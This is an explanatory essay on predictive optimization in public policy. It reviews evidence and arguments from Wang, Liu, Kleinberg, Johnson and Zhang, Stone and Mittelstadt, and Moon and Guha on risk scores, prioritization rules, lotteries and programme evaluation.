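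An American unemployment programme shows that a model's accuracy may not indicate how well a programme based on it works. The model predicted how long people would claim benefits, and the programme required those with the longest predicted claims to use re-employment services. The model was more accurate than earlier ones in other states. When a local office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random, so researchers could measure the programme's effect at different scores.

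People in the programme returned to work sooner and earned more in total. But the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much someone gained, and people at moderate risk gained most. A more accurate model would not have allocated places any better. Many participants went back to work around the time the compulsory services began, so the programme may have worked partly because people wanted to avoid those services.

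Two education programmes also had different effects. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin gave its schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, and an observational study found weak effects or none. One likely reason is that the Georgia students got advice, while Wisconsin gave schools little guidance on using the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them.

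A trial's design can affect its result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated a pretrial risk score for every defendant over 30 months and randomly decided in which cases the judge would see it. Showing judges the score barely changed their decisions overall, although they became more lenient towards women. Liu and colleagues point out that people are more likely to ignore information they see only some of the time. A trial that gave some judges the score in every case and other judges no score might have found a larger effect.

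Evaluating an algorithm by its effects also makes it possible to compare it with other uses of the money. Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a programme, and 60 of the people its model selects would have been unemployed for a long time. A better model would raise this to 70. If the office instead bought 50 more places and half of the additional people were at risk, the programme would reach 85 people at risk. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) is part of a line of research on this choice, which includes a case study of unemployment in Germany. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of this research, adding places usually achieves more than improving the predictions when places are very scarce. The best choice still depends on what each option costs.

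Evaluating effects still requires a target, because researchers have to measure the effects by some outcome. Suppose a hospital runs a perfect randomized trial of a care programme and judges the programme by patients' later costs. If the programme brings treatment to people who previously went without, their health improves and their costs may rise. The trial would then correctly measure an increase in cost, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the programme had failed.

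People can also game an outcome used in evaluation. Hospitals ranked by how their patients fare have a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Liu and colleagues cite research on the American Board of Veterans' Appeals, which lowered its standard of review so that it could keep reporting high accuracy. Researchers can reduce these problems by measuring several outcomes, including some that nobody is rewarded for, and by checking how much their conclusion depends on assumptions about how the outcomes differ from the goal. Even with these checks, an insurer that wants to spend less can use a well-designed trial to find the policy that saves it the most money.

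### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think the problems go beyond the choice of target. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they identified 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and they examined eight for seven shortcomings:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
- The target may differ from the construct.
- The people a model scores may differ from those it learned from.
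- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
- People may have no practical way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They also cite failures outside the eight. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. Some courts use it in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, which leads them to detain too many people. The health-care technology company Epic said that its model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranked patients correctly at least 76 percent of the time, but an independent study put the figure at 63 percent.

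Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven shortcomings apply to all eight systems and that technical fixes can't remove them. They want the burden to be on developers to show that a system is not harmful, rather than on critics to show that it is.

The wording of the thesis in "Against Predictive Optimization" has changed. In the 2022 abstract, the shortcomings make predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract published in 2024, they cause it to "fail on its own terms". The February 2023 draft used the earlier phrase in its abstract and the later one in its introduction. The demand that developers justify their systems stayed the same, and the project's web page still calls such systems illegitimate by default.

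The new wording claims that the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, and no longer addresses who has the right to make these decisions. It is also more sweeping in one way, because a presumption allows for exceptions, while "fail" seems to apply to the whole category.

The evidence for such a verdict is uneven. Wang and colleagues judge eight systems on seven shortcomings, and mark 34 of the 56 judgements as resting on partial or circumstantial evidence. Often, this means they extended findings from a similar system or supplied their own analysis. Of the 22 judgements with concrete evidence, 12 concern two systems, COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They have no concrete evidence of any of the seven shortcomings for Velogica, a life-insurance model. The researchers attribute such gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of outside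 research. That is plausible, but missing evidence can't show that a system fails.

The eight systems are not a random sample either. Wang and colleagues chose them because they were consequential and well documented, and found candidates partly through news coverage, which favours controversial ones. They also drew the seven objections from past controversies.

The claim that predictive optimization's shortcomings are inherent is partly a matter of definition. A developer can run experiments to learn who benefits, or replace a complex model with a simple one that people can understand and contest. Wang and colleagues recommend both, but note that each change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization. An improved system may therefore avoid the criticism because it no longer counts as predictive optimization.

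The argument that developers should bear the burden of proof holds even if some systems work. Developers choose the target, hold the data and profit from the sale, and they can test a system far more easily than the people it scores can. How much they should have to prove can depend on the stakes. Wang and colleagues require less proof from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than from a court that decides whom to jail.

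Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone uses power, not what entitles them to it. Being better than a friend at managing their money doesn't give you the right to manage it. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat these qualities as necessary for legitimacy, not sufficient. Still, a debate only about performance could lead people to think that a good enough model needs no further authority.

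Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can supply this authority when the stakes are high. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and few people understand the models well enough to give meaningful consent. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization. On this view, a housing agency already authorized to set its own priorities may use them, but a more accurate score designed by a private vendor would need new approval.

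### When prediction is enough

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), the best-known defence of prediction, argues that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For that, you need only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and its benefit is obvious. By contrast, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with and without it.

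Its main example is hip and knee replacement. A patient who dies within a year of the operation goes through the pain of recovery with little time to enjoy the result. The researchers predicted which Medicare patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

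Wang and colleagues object that the model would be wrong about nearly four out of five of the patients it turned down. This is true, but it leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. If 5 percent of those patients died within the year, about 46,600 of the 49,045 would survive it, compared with 38,533 of the patients turned down.

Their objection about benefit is stronger. The calculation assumes that everyone who survives the year gains equally, but a frail patient in severe pain may gain more from ten good months than a healthier one does from several years. Patients also differ in how much risk they will accept, and the model doesn't account for this. So even in this example, deciding whether to operate requires some knowledge of the operation's effects, although a doctor could reasonably use the prediction when discussing surgery with a patient.

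Wang and colleagues report finding no real-world problem in which prediction alone was enough to choose the best action. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that prediction alone is enough to direct help only if some action would benefit everyone, whatever their circumstances. When such an action is cheap, an institution can often skip the prediction. For example, court date reminders reduce missed appearances, and a court can send them to every defendant.

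### What hand-written priorities achieve

Another defence of prediction is that the alternatives may be worse. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) describes one alternative, *categorical prioritization*, which many American agencies use to decide whom to help. Officials choose which attributes matter, turn measures such as income into categories, and write rules that give some categories priority. Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers, which help people on low incomes pay rent, and formulas for funding schools.

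The earlier conference paper *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (2019) describes a "transparency paradox". Anyone can see that housing authorities favour veterans over households with heavy rent burdens, but not why. Politically influential groups may get priority more easily than stigmatized ones, such as people with addictions who are at high risk of homelessness. To build a model that predicts homelessness, officials would at least have to name the outcome they want to prevent, and the model might rank those people higher.

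Johnson and Zhang also found that strict rules of proof can exclude people who qualify. For example, some parents are better able than others to get through the procedures school districts use to certify a child's disability. A model could use administrative records instead, which would spare families the paperwork.

These are good reasons to compare an algorithm with the rules it would replace, and *A Baseline that Matters* proposes such rules as a standard benchmark. But the housing evidence doesn't quite show that hand-written priorities miss their stated aims, because authorities had rarely stated any. Liu and colleagues describe the priorities as a loose mixture of values, including ties to the local community, health needs and traditional ideas about who deserves help. Officials who favour veterans, for example, may be trying to reward service rather than prevent homelessness, and a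 prediction of homelessness would leave that aim out.

Administrative records have gaps too. The Allegheny tool's data mostly cover families who use public services, because they don't include private therapy or private drug treatment. That exposes poorer families to more scrutiny. In a programme that offers help, the same gap could exclude people who need support but have never asked for it.

Much of what Johnson and Zhang want from algorithms does not require machine learning. Officials can write down an outcome, test their existing categories against it and change the rules. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. Agencies seldom run such tests because they are slow and expensive, but so is a proper evaluation of an algorithm.

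### Priority groups and lotteries

When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues consider this a success. Age groups reflected risk, since older people were more likely to die. Health-care workers came early partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, which a prediction of death would leave out. People could understand the rules, argue about them and roughly work out when their turn would come. But the groups were less precise than an individual ranking, so a healthy person just above an age limit could get a vaccine before a sicker one just below it.

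A *partial lottery* draws at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It is useful when decision-makers can identify weak candidates from the available information but can't reliably rank the good ones. For example, a college could hold one among applicants whom a model ranks in the top fifth when trained on some samples of past decisions but not others.

In the earlier bell-curve example, with a correlation of 0.5 between target and goal, the top 3 percent averaged 1.13 on the goal. Students drawn by lottery from the top 10 percent would average 0.88. With a correlation of 0.9, the lottery would lower the average from 2.04 to 1.58. A lottery therefore lowers the average less when the target is weak, and it may not lower it at all if the very highest scores are mostly luck. Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries are unsuitable for some decisions, such as setting bail, where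 similar cases call for the same treatment.

Priority rules can also favour groups they don't mention. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter data from a large North American city to simulate giving permanent housing to families before single adults. With enough housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants would get a home, compared with 4.4 percent of other residents, because a larger share of refugee claimants were in families. Reserving 70 percent of the housing for families and 30 percent for single adults would roughly halve the difference.

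Moon and Guha point out that officials may consider a gap of one percentage point negligible, but a single adult in the shelter may see that refugee claimants are about a quarter more likely to get a home, although the rule never mentions refugees.
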